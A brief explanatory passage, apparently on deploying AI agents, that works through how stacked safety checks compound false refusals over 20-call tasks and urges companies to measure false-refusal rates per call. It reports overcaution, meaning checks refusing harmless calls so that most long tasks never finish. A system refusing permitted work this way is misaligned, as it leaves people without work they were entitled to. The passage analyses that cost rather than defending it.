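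Adding checks can catch mistakes that a single check misses, but each check also refuses some harmless calls. Suppose a check wrongly refuses 2% of harmless calls and any refusal ends the task. Then 67% of 20-call tasks would finish with one check, but only 30% with three independent checks. If each check wrongly refused only 0.2% of calls, 89% would finish with three. A company that adds checks has to measure false refusals per call, because a rate that looks negligible for one check can stop most long tasks.
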